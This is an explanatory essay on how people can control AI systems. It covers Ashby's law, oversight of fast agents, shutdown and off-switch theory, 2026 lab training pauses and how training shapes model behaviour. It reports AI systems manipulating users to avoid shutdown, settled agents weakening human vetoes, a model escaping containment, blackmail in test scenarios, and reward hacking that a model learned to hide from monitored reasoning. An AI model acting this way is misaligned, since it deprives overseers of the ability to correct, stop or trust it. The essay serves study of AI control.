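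Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this help from the surroundings "buffering". It also warns that a popular version of the law, under which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, is false in general. A bacterium, for example, has only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poison in quite a complex environment.

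Ashby's law alone does not show that humans cannot control AI systems more capable than themselves, although some people think it does. Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment, because it is a theorem about how entries can be arranged in a table. No invention can overthrow it, but it implies nothing about AI until somebody has shown that the table for some AI system has the right form. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, calls applications of the law to institutions "more art than science". The same is true of applying it to AI at present, since nobody knows how to count the disturbances that a research agent might produce.

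The law is more useful when stated in terms of information. A regulator can respond only to the information it receives, and it can send only a limited number of orders. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each with a variety of a million bits a day in its manoeuvres. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits, less than 6 per cent of the ten million he would need for complete regulation. Even with complete information about the enemy, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. Ashby likewise concluded that Hitler had "just 1 man-power" as a regulator, although people commonly described his control over Germany as total.

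### The slow chief executive

The general's problem gets worse if his opponents speed up and he does not. Aguirre bases an analogy on this difference in speed in *Control Inversion*, the paper that contains his five-part test of control. A woman runs a company that operates 50 times faster than she does. While she works a 40-hour week, the company gets through 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks. If it keeps running during her eight hours of sleep, it gets through another ten working weeks, which could be enough time to launch a product and withdraw it.

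She can lose control even if everyone in the company is loyal. If she takes what feels to her like ten minutes to sign a contract, the manager who needs her signature waits more than eight hours. It is sensible for him to ask for authority to sign small contracts himself, and for her to agree. Then someone asks for authority to sign medium-sized ones. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, well-meaning staff find ways to "route around" her until the company can run in real time. Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

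She can still decide matters that change slowly compared with the rest of the company's work, such as what business it is in, whether to sell it, and perhaps who runs each division. *Polycentric control and requisite variety* (2023) compares each layer of an organisation to a filter that picks up only signals in a certain range of speeds. The time a layer takes to collect information, process it and act on it limits that range, and leaders at the top mostly set general goals. The slow chief executive can do that, but she can't handle a price war or a product recall, and she can't correct a misreading of her goals until the company has been acting on it for months. Even her large decisions depend on options that other people drew up and on summaries that are out of date by the time she has read them.

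The figure of 50 is only an illustration, and no single ratio would fit all of an AI system's work. An agent may write a program in minutes and then wait weeks for a laboratory to grow cells or a court to set a date. People have time to look at its work during such waits. But Aguirre thinks superintelligence would also exceed people in the complexity and depth of its thought, so a supervisor with plenty of time might still be unable to understand what she was reading.

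Ordinary companies also have slow controllers. Directors who meet a few times a year can remove a chief executive, and most people would say this gives them some real control. However, they rely on accountants, auditors and lawyers who work at the company's speed. The slow chief executive has no such help unless she can find assistants who work that fast.

### Regulating only what matters

The chief executive may not need to know most of what she misses. On Ashby's account, a regulator succeeds if it keeps outcomes within an acceptable set, and it can ignore differences between outcomes inside that set. The chief executive, for example, doesn't care what colour the brochures are. A contributor to the Future of Life Institute's *human control principle* makes a similar point about a walking machine. People won't decide where each foot lands, but they will have accepted that the machine decides,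 provided its decisions don't conflict with a higher-level command.

This is a complete answer to the popular version of Ashby's law, and it is enough for many real systems. It works best when only a few things matter and problems with them show up early. For example, a chief executive who checks the company's cash balance often enough can ignore thousands of transactions.

But Baum and colleagues emphasise that an agent's many small actions can have severe consequences together, even when each carries low stakes. Suppose the mail agent declines invitations from a neighbouring field, one at a time and always for a defensible reason. After two years the research group has no friends left in that field, though no single message was important enough to appear on a list of things that matter.

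The reply also weakens when the system adapts. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* recounts Wiener's comparison of the engineer's opponent to a demon, which is more dangerous if it adjusts its play like a game player than if it lashes out at random. An agent that learns from being scored on a few measured outcomes may neglect the unmeasured ones, without any ill will, because neglecting them doesn't lower its score. The supervisor then has to keep adding to her list, and the more capable the agent is, the more places she might have to look.

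### Staff and machines as amplifiers

A controller can get others to do the regulating. Ashby showed that if one party chooses a target and an obedient regulator deals perfectly with every disturbance, the party who chose the target has complete control over the outcome. The owner of the water bath turns a dial once and need not know about cold flasks. She has to send only 3 bits to pick among eight targets, however many disturbances there are. Ashby's figure of one man-power therefore seems too low for a dictator with obedient officials, although it may be right for what the dictator could regulate alone.

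The difficulty is in the words "perfect" and "obeys". Human staff add delay and lose information. An article from MIT Sloan says that hierarchies exist because one person could not manage a thousand people, and that data going up the chain is aggregated, summarised and debated until the market has moved. Staff as slow as the chief executive would make things worse for her. She needs fast assistants, but they too would have 50 working weeks for every one of hers, and she would have to control them as well.

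She can still gain control by using assistants, even though every amplifier must itself be watched, because the assistants can be easier to control than the company. A program that blocks payments above a certain sum can be short enough for a person to read line by line, even if the agent it restricts is far too complicated for anyone to understand. People can also test an AI monitor by planting mistakes and counting how many it finds, which is easier than checking everything the monitor reads.

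The gain shrinks as the monitor's task becomes subtler. To judge whether a research agent's experiment was honest, a monitor may have to be about as capable as the agent, and then the supervisor understands the monitor no better than the agent. Adding a second monitor helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of errors together miss 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but still miss 10 per cent if they are copies of one model and always miss the same errors. In that case, the supervisor may still be more confident than before.

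*The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* goes further and argues that even a superintelligent machine could not control its own effects, because its hardware cannot measure and model all its interactions with a more complex world. The paper is probably right that no machine could track all its effects, but people control a good deal without tracking every effect of what they do. The argument also needs to show that the untracked effects would include some that ruin something people care about, and the world's complexity alone does not show this.

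### Limits set in advance

Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that people are "simply not quick enough to respond to ultrafast events", in a discussion that included automated stock trading. Stock exchanges deal with this limit by deciding beforehand how large a fall in prices should halt trading and having a computer apply the rule. Officials can therefore spend months choosing the threshold without delaying the halt itself.

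Baum and colleagues develop this idea for AI agents and call it "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts, the person responsible writes a "normative agenda", a structured set of rules, constraints, values and conditions for handing a decision back to her. The head of the research group might forbid the agent to send unpublished results to anyone outside the group, let it decline conference invitations unless they come from former students, and require it to pass on any message that mentions a lawyer. Afterwards she reviews the agent's logs and recorded reasons, and revises the agenda.

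She still has a feedback loop, but it runs once a week instead of once a message, and she corrects a rule. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in medicine, where a radiologist corrects one AI-written report while a designer watches for a decline over many reports and retrains the system. Baum and colleagues would keep the fast loop, with hand-back conditions that determine when a person should step in during the work, so that people can save their attention for those moments.

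Managers have always controlled subordinates partly by setting goals first and judging results later. But a human subordinate also learns much that nobody writes down, and his manager can ask whether he understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent offers no reliable equivalent, because it has had no professional upbringing and a conversation may not change its underlying dispositions. People therefore have to spell out their broader purposes. A self-driving car, for example, might brake and merge faultlessly and still fail to serve its driver's aim of getting home safely rather than quickly.

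Spelling out the rules is hard because they have to fit situations that have not happened yet. A 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby holds that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. "Model" has a technical meaning in the proof, but in practice, if the head of the group has no idea what the agent will meet, she can write only crude rules. A spending cap, for example, needs almost no foresight because it works whatever the money is for, but it also blocks sensible purchases and does nothing about a leaked manuscript.

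Handing back unforeseen cases helps as long as there are few of them. If the agent deals with 300 messages a day and refers 1 per cent to her, she gets three, which she can read with care. At 20 per cent she gets sixty, and is again doing much of the work she wanted to delegate. The slow chief executive is worse off, because with each referral part of the company must either stop for what its staff experience as days, or carry on and get her answer too late.

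Setting limits in advance goes further than the other two replies because it lets people make the decision when they have time to think. It is most convincing for bounded tasks whose mistakes can be undone, such as handling most of the research group's mail. It still needs amplifiers, because something has to apply the limits at the agent's speed. A payment cap holds even when the agent has misread its instructions if the bank refuses every payment above it, but a cap that is only written in those instructions depends on the agent following them. If it fails on Monday, a supervisor who reads the logs on Friday may only then find out.

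## The power to stop an AI system

A supervisor who discovers on Friday that a limit failed on Monday can still stop the agent. That won't undo the week's mistakes, but it should prevent more. Stopping a program is easy when it runs on one known computer, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that an off switch is often a practical and effective safeguard. Stopping gets harder when the program runs on many machines, when people depend on it, when it can influence the person at the switch, or when the danger comes from systems nobody has built yet.

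### Three things that people can stop

Suppose an AI agent balances a city's electricity supply while the company that built it trains a more capable successor. The city could stop the current agent, the company could stop the training run, and governments could try to stop anyone from building more capable agents of this kind.

As at the hospital, the city can stop the running agent only if someone notices the trouble in time and there is another way to provide the service. The city also needs someone who can find all the components causing the trouble and has the authority and means to isolate them. If the agent runs as several copies in different data centres, and other programs act on its output, switching off one copy may not stop the process. An order that has already reached a power station will also stand until somebody cancels it.

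If the agent simply stopped, the city might be worse off than before. *ARCHES* therefore treats shutdown as a kind of handoff, in which the system leaves the situation in a state that people, or another system, can safely take over. Companies prepare for an important employee falling ill by writing down what she does, so that colleagues can continue her work. But a handoff that works for one person may fail for a group. A car can return control to its driver, whereas an automated air traffic system would have to hand many aircraft to many controllers, who would then have to coordinate.

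The training run is easier to stop in one way, because no city relies on a half-trained successor. To stop it, the company needs control of its computers and a decision from someone with the authority to make it. The company should also stop its own staff from using the unfinished model, because the model can cause trouble long before release. The drawback of stopping is mostly delay. But the company can save the model and resume training later, so a pause achieves little unless people use the time to change something.

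Nobody can simply switch off a whole line of AI development. Those who want to stop it have to dissuade or prevent everyone who could continue it from doing so, and they need a way to find people who continue in secret. They also have to act on less evidence than people shutting down a running system, because nobody has yet seen how the systems they want to stop would behave.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

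Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt worked out in *Human Control* when a shutdown command protects the person who gives it. Their example is a highly capable chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Some users benefit from the conversation and others would be better off without it. The chatbot can steer the conversation to influence whether a user asks it to stop. If the user does ask, it might open a new window and carry on.

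Write H = 0 for the user's request to shut down, and S = 0 for the event that the chatbot, along with any other agents it has started, does shut down. U is how well things turn out for the user, with zero as neutral, and U₀ is how well they would turn out if the chatbot shut down. K is what the user knows when deciding, P is probability, and E is the expected value, or average weighted by probability. Carey and Everitt set three conditions, given here in slightly simplified notation:

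- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the user asks for shutdown, the chatbot certainly shuts down. The "do" means that this must hold even if someone forces the request to occur in a situation where the user would not normally make it.
- Vigilance: if E[U | K] < E[U₀ | K], then H = 0. Whenever the user's information implies that going on is worse than stopping, the user asks for shutdown.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. On average, shutting down leaves the user no worse off than neutral.

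An invented example shows why obedience is not enough. Suppose that ten people use the chatbot. Five of them gain 1 each from a long conversation, the other five lose 3 each, and anyone who stops early neither gains nor loses. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone and obeys every request, the first five stay, the others leave, and the average gain is ½.

Suppose the chatbot would obey any request to stop, but tells every user that its most useful advice is coming next. All ten stay, and the average is (5 − 15) / 10 = −1. The chatbot disobeys no one, because it has persuaded everyone not to give the order. Vigilance fails because five people who should have asked for shutdown did not.

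A chatbot can also get round a user who is both obeyed and vigilant. Suppose it gradually becomes the only keeper of one user's passwords and appointments, so that shutting it down would cost him 10. Going on costs him 3. He is right not to ask for shutdown, and he still ends up at −3. Caution excludes this case, because his result after a shutdown would be −10. (A costly shutdown also weakens a veto in bargaining, even if nobody made it costly on purpose.)

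### What the three conditions guarantee

Carey and Everitt prove that if all three conditions hold, the user's expected result is zero or better. The proof divides the situations a user might be in according to whether continuing is worse than stopping, given what the user knows. Where it is worse, a vigilant user asks for shutdown and an obedient agent shuts down, so the user gets the result of shutdown. In the other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The user therefore does at least as well as with shutdown in every situation, and averaging over them gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀]. By caution, E[U₀] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

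This guarantee is modest. An agent that always shut itself down immediately and harmlessly would satisfy it. The guarantee covers only the average outcome for the user, so a particular user may still do badly, and a user's request might harm other people. It also allows some manipulation. An agent could talk people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, as long as the user was better off overall.

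The assumptions are much less modest, especially the assumption that the user is vigilant. A vigilant user interprets the evidence correctly every time, allowing for how often the chatbot's reassurances are false. If 99 conversations each bring a gain of 1, and in the hundredth the user misses a danger that brings a loss of 1,000, the average is about −9. Users could guarantee vigilance by always asking for shutdown, but then the system would be useless to them. Better information about what the agent is going to do lets them ask less often.

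The definitions of vigilance and caution also refer to what is really good for the user. A developer who could specify that exactly could build an agent that pursued it directly, and would need a shutdown command much less. Corrigibility was supposed to help when developers had got the user's interests wrong. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and point to partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, tools for detecting lies, and penalties for side effects that are hard to reverse. They also show that three earlier methods for making agents accept shutdown work only under strong assumptions. So their theorem states what developers should aim for but doesn't give them a practical way to achieve it. The three conditions are still useful to testers, who can look for violations without knowing what the agent intends, because all three concern behaviour and its results.

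Carey and Everitt use an example to show why a stop command matters even if the agent can tell when it ought to stop. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates the user, works out what is good for him anyway, and then does the opposite of what he says. It shuts down in all the right cases. If his values then change so that he cares only about being obeyed, the chatbot still does the opposite of what he says, and he is worse off than if it had shut down. An agent that obeyed him and kept him vigilant would avoid this problem, because he could still stop it after changing his mind.

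### An agent with a reason to leave the switch alone

An agent that earns points for conversation time can't earn any after shutdown, so it has a reason to violate all three conditions. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot that has a reason to meet them, because it aims to benefit a human but isn't sure what the human wants.

The robot moves first. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses Uₐ for the action's value to the human, which the human knows and the robot can only estimate, and gives switching off a value of 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth E[max(Uₐ, 0)], because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. This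 is never less than the value of acting without asking, E[Uₐ], or the value of switching off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 4 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. Waiting and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average, six times as much, because the human will prevent the bad outcome.

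The human does not have to be perfect. If she makes the wrong decision one time in five, waiting is still worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 5 = 1.52. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure the action is good, acting at once is worth 3.91, while waiting for her is worth only about 3.16. The robot then does better by disabling the switch. The argument therefore holds only if the human is fairly rational and the robot is unsure enough to benefit from her judgement.

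The robot might also be confident but wrong about what the human wants. It would then have little reason to wait for her decision, even though this is when she most needs the switch. Developers can't solve this just by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *ARCHES* notes that a robot too unsure of its aims will do its job badly.

### An agent that has made up its mind

In *The Veto Variable* (2026), Aaron Kingsley Clark of Eastern University (not the Clark who works at Anthropic) examines the opposite kind of agent, a "settled" one. A settled agent takes its goal as fixed and gives no weight to the possibility that an override might correct the goal or the agent's mistakes in pursuing it, so it treats the human veto only as a risk.

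Suppose a settled agent runs a public health programme and expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody interferes. There is a 2 per cent chance that officials will override it, which would reduce the result by 50 units, so it expects 100 − 0.02 × 50 = 99. It would expect one more unit if the officials never overrode it. The calculation would be the same if the units were paper clips instead of years of healthy life.

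Clark argues that giving the agent a kind goal would protect the officials' lives but not their veto. An agent that aims at human well-being can't kill the officials without harming some of the people it is supposed to help. But it can make an override less likely by influencing them or by becoming indispensable, and neither has to make anyone unhappy. The officials would keep a veto they never used. They would then have only *nominal control*, which exists on paper but no longer changes what happens.

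Even if the agent did have to make the officials miserable, a goal that adds up everyone's well-being might not deter it. With ten officials in a population of a million, ruining all ten lives would reduce total well-being by at most 0.001 per cent, while eliminating the risk of an override gains about 1 per cent in the example. The loss would outweigh the gain only if at least 1 per cent of the population, or 10,000 people, held the veto. These figures are invented, and Clark declines to give any because they would rest on guesses. The comparison also assumes, as Clark stipulates without evidence, that the most the goal could achieve equals the population's total well-being.

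As Clark says, the argument shows that a settled agent has an incentive to weaken the veto, not that it will, because it might have no way of doing so that is worth the trouble. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that agents with randomly chosen desires would have at most an even chance of acting to promote their own survival. Clark replies that his own argument doesn't depend on how the goal is chosen, because shutdown hinders any goal that takes time to achieve. He accepts that his argument leaves out agents with incomplete preferences, which for some pairs of outcomes neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. Some researchers want to build such agents for this reason.

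The robot in the off-switch game and Clark's agent can have equally kind goals, but only the robot expects to learn something from an override. A surgeon may be certain that she wants her patient to recover and still want a nurse to count the sponges, because she knows that she sometimes leaves one inside. She is not settled by Clark's definition, which requires an agent to be sure of its competence as well as its goal. Clark agrees that the incentive reverses for an agent that is unsure of its goal, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are reasonably rational. The two results are therefore compatible, and in the off-switch game too, a robot that becomes certain the action is good loses by waiting for a human who might wrongly stop it.

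Nobody yet knows which kind of agent training produces, and this is what matters in practice. Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests, including tests by the non-profit Palisade Research in 2025, but those results don't show whether the models had settled goals in Clark's sense.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On Friday 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Its agents had been searching federal government websites and had done things that nobody asked them to do. Within hours the company decided to pause the training of its latest models, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The timing suggests that these incidents were the trigger, but OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to a separate event, the escape of an internal research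 model from its training environment on 20 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. The model briefly had limited access to the internet. (The Reuters story in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the escape to 2 September.)

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on 1 October, six days after it decided to pause and eleven days after the escape, if that happened on 20 September. The pause also covered the company's internal use of these models. KSL reported that when training restarted, the models no longer had internet access, and the company began searching its research systems for other weaknesses that might let a model escape.

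The pause shows that a leading company can stop its own training at short notice and use the time to change something. It is much weaker evidence about whether the company would stop for a year. OpenAI spoke of a real competitive disadvantage, but six days is a small part of a development schedule. The company also judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, so OpenAI had evidently restarted before finding all the weaknesses. TechSpot reported that a kill switch had failed, which would mean OpenAI could halt its training programme more reliably than it could stop one escaping model.

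This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first followed a July attack by its models on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

Anthropic used the same power before training began. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company mainly wanted to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no particular incident forced the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The delay is several times longer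 than OpenAI's September pause, but both companies stopped only their own work.

### Stopping a whole line of development

A company can stop its own training at any time, but it can't make its competitors stop, so it may fall behind if it pauses alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two labs each get a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, even though each would get 3 if both paused.

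People inside the labs have said they want a power to stop that does not yet exist. In June 2026 Anthropic said slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, and OpenAI followed with a similar statement, as Gizmodo reported. In July staff from several leading labs signed a letter asking for tools to help the world "pace" development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later.

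The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to be catastrophic, has drafted a treaty to create the power to stop an AI system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without involving other countries, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes that the two countries lead a coalition that eventually covers the world.

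The treaty would ban anyone from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations to train a model. Some models that already existed in 2025 had used more than that. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

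Such a limit would not last without restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for the same level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²², which someone with 16 chips could complete in under two months. The treaty would therefore ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, while allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

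Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until a system looks dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and a ban on training comes too late once a dangerous model exists. Governments would then also have to control how people used the model, which would take more intrusive monitoring. They are especially worried about AI that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find more efficient methods and so get round limits on chips. Anthropic's 14-day wait suggests that this concern is no longer remote, since the rule would have little point unless new models already helped to build later ones.

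The proposal has serious drawbacks, most of which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. People would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. Governments would gain powers to monitor computers and scientists that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That justifies comparing the two risks, but it doesn't show that the safeguards they suggest, such as multilateral checks and narrowly defined powers, would keep working throughout a halt that may last decades. The halt would end only after researchers had built a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed on methods that work.

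They also concede that the political will does not exist. In September 2026, a few days after agreeing with Xi to share information about AI dangers, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Even if both governments signed, the treaty would let them keep their chips so that people could continue using existing AI. A country that broke the agreement could then start training quickly, and the others might have little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give the others a decade or more of warning, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

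## The power to shape what AI becomes

A country that destroyed its AI chips would prevent anyone there from training new models, but it would have no say in what existing models are like. Developers decide that through a series of choices, from whether to build a system to how they update it years later. The result matches some of these choices much more closely than others.

### The decision to build, and the data

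Suppose a company wants to sell schools an AI tutor that teaches arithmetic to ten-year-olds. It can choose not to build the tutor, or to build something else, such as a program that helps teachers mark homework. If it does build the tutor, the product will probably be able to do more than the company wanted, because the cheapest way to make a good tutor is to start from a general-purpose model. Such a model can also write a child's history essay or discuss her parents' divorce, and the company would have to work to prevent this.

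General-purpose models get most of their knowledge in *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Developers choose the text, and some results follow closely from that choice. For example, a model that has seen no Portuguese won't speak it. Developers may be able to control a model's knowledge even more closely. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to confine dual-use knowledge (knowledge that people could use for good or harm) to separate modules of a model, which developers can switch on or off.

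But a model also learns things from its training text that nobody intended to teach it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the safety training of Claude, Anthropic's model, had not prepared it for such unfamiliar situations because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In their view, the model fell back on pretraining, treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, and behaved as AIs in such stories do. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

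To repair the damage, the researchers then trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories about AIs behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

### Rewards

After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. The company might score each arithmetic lesson by how many questions the child answers correctly at the end. The company wants the children to understand arithmetic, but the tutor can also earn a high score by hinting so heavily that the child only has to copy the answer. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing what the reward was for.

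Penalising such shortcuts may not stop them, because the penalty is itself a reward that a model can satisfy in the wrong way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer in that reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

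In fact, features of the model's solutions that tend to go with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, which is only an assumption, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned, although it comes from one small run.

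The developers set out to discourage shortcuts and got a model that discussed them less. This also weakened their oversight, because written reasoning is one of the few places where people can see that a model is about to take a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The reasoning stays a reliable source of information only if Google does not try to shape it.

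Developers may eventually be able to predict such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It starts from the premise that explanations of why traits spread in training are still mostly qualitative, which suggests that developers are far from being able to predict a model's character from the reward they choose.

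### Putting wishes into writing

The company could also write down what it wants, for example that the tutor should help children think for themselves. The largest developers publish long documents of this kind. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called Claude's constitution.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily take their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the company dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.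 That is sensible, but more then depends on how a model comes to understand a word like "care".

Claude's constitution has effects mainly because Anthropic turns it into training material, whereas a country's constitution has effects because judges and officials read it and act on it. For one set of material, Kutasov and colleagues divided Claude's constitution into sections and had Claude invent conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted the answers, then rewrote them to fit the relevant section as well as possible. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the model they trained misbehaved in 19 per cent of tests instead of about 1 per cent. The constitution's effect therefore depended heavily on a step that its readers would not know about, and a model did most of the interpreting.

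The same experiments compared several ways of training a model to resist temptation. The tests placed it in fictional situations where it could advance its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
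| The same kind of example, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of these explained examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The plain examples helped surprisingly little. Every one showed an AI behaving well in a situation much like the test, yet the model still misbehaved more than two-thirds as often as before. The advice reduced misbehavior far more with a tenth of the material, although in those conversations the user had the dilemma and the AI had nothing at stake.

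Training on the advice also generalised better. In a broader audit of behaviour, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best overall, ahead of the one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like situations. Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on situations like those in the tests. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like situations risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

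They acknowledge that they can't fully explain why documents teach the constitution better than chats do, and that the experiments used models that are no longer among the most capable. A model trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself, so it had apparently learned the description without fully applying it to itself.

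Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, gave false labels to data for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. These findings are consistent with the May experiments, which showed that some methods work much better than others, but they suggest that even developers who have written down what they want, and trained for it by the best methods they know, should expect surprises in situations they haven't tested.

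### Tests, release terms and updates

When the tutor is nearly ready, the company tests it, deciding what to test and what counts as good enough. These decisions affect the tutor only if someone acts on a failure. If the tutor gives away too many answers, the company can look for the cause, or it can train the tutor on the test questions until it passes. A tutor trained that way will do well on the test even if it still gives away answers in lessons unlike the test questions.

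But training against tests can work. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in models working on long tasks, and found that models that improved on the tests also behaved more safely in real use. One cause of the failures was that the models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When OpenAI trained them to remember better, they kept to the user's wishes for longer. That may explain the difference from Claude Sonnet 4.5, since remembering instructions helps with almost any task, and a model that has learned to recognise a blackmail story may have learned nothing else.

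Release terms settle who may use the tutor, for what, and on whose computers. The company might sell it only to schools and block it at night. As long as the tutor runs on the company's own computers, the company can largely enforce these terms by refusing requests. If the company publishes the tutor's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with a suitable computer can run the tutor at any hour and retrain it for another purpose. The company must then rely on users to follow the terms voluntarily or on legal action to enforce them.

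An update can reach every copy the company runs, perhaps overnight, so the company can revise its choices faster this way than at any other stage of shaping the AI. But an update usually involves more training, and the results of training are uncertain. The company may train its AI tutor to stop giving away answers, then find later that the tutor has also become discouraging, a change that nobody chose and no test covered.

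### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general obstacle to this kind of power in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what its harmful effects will be. Once the effects are clear, the technology has become so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is expensive and slow. One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. People had built their towns around cars by the time they understood what cars would do to cities and the air.

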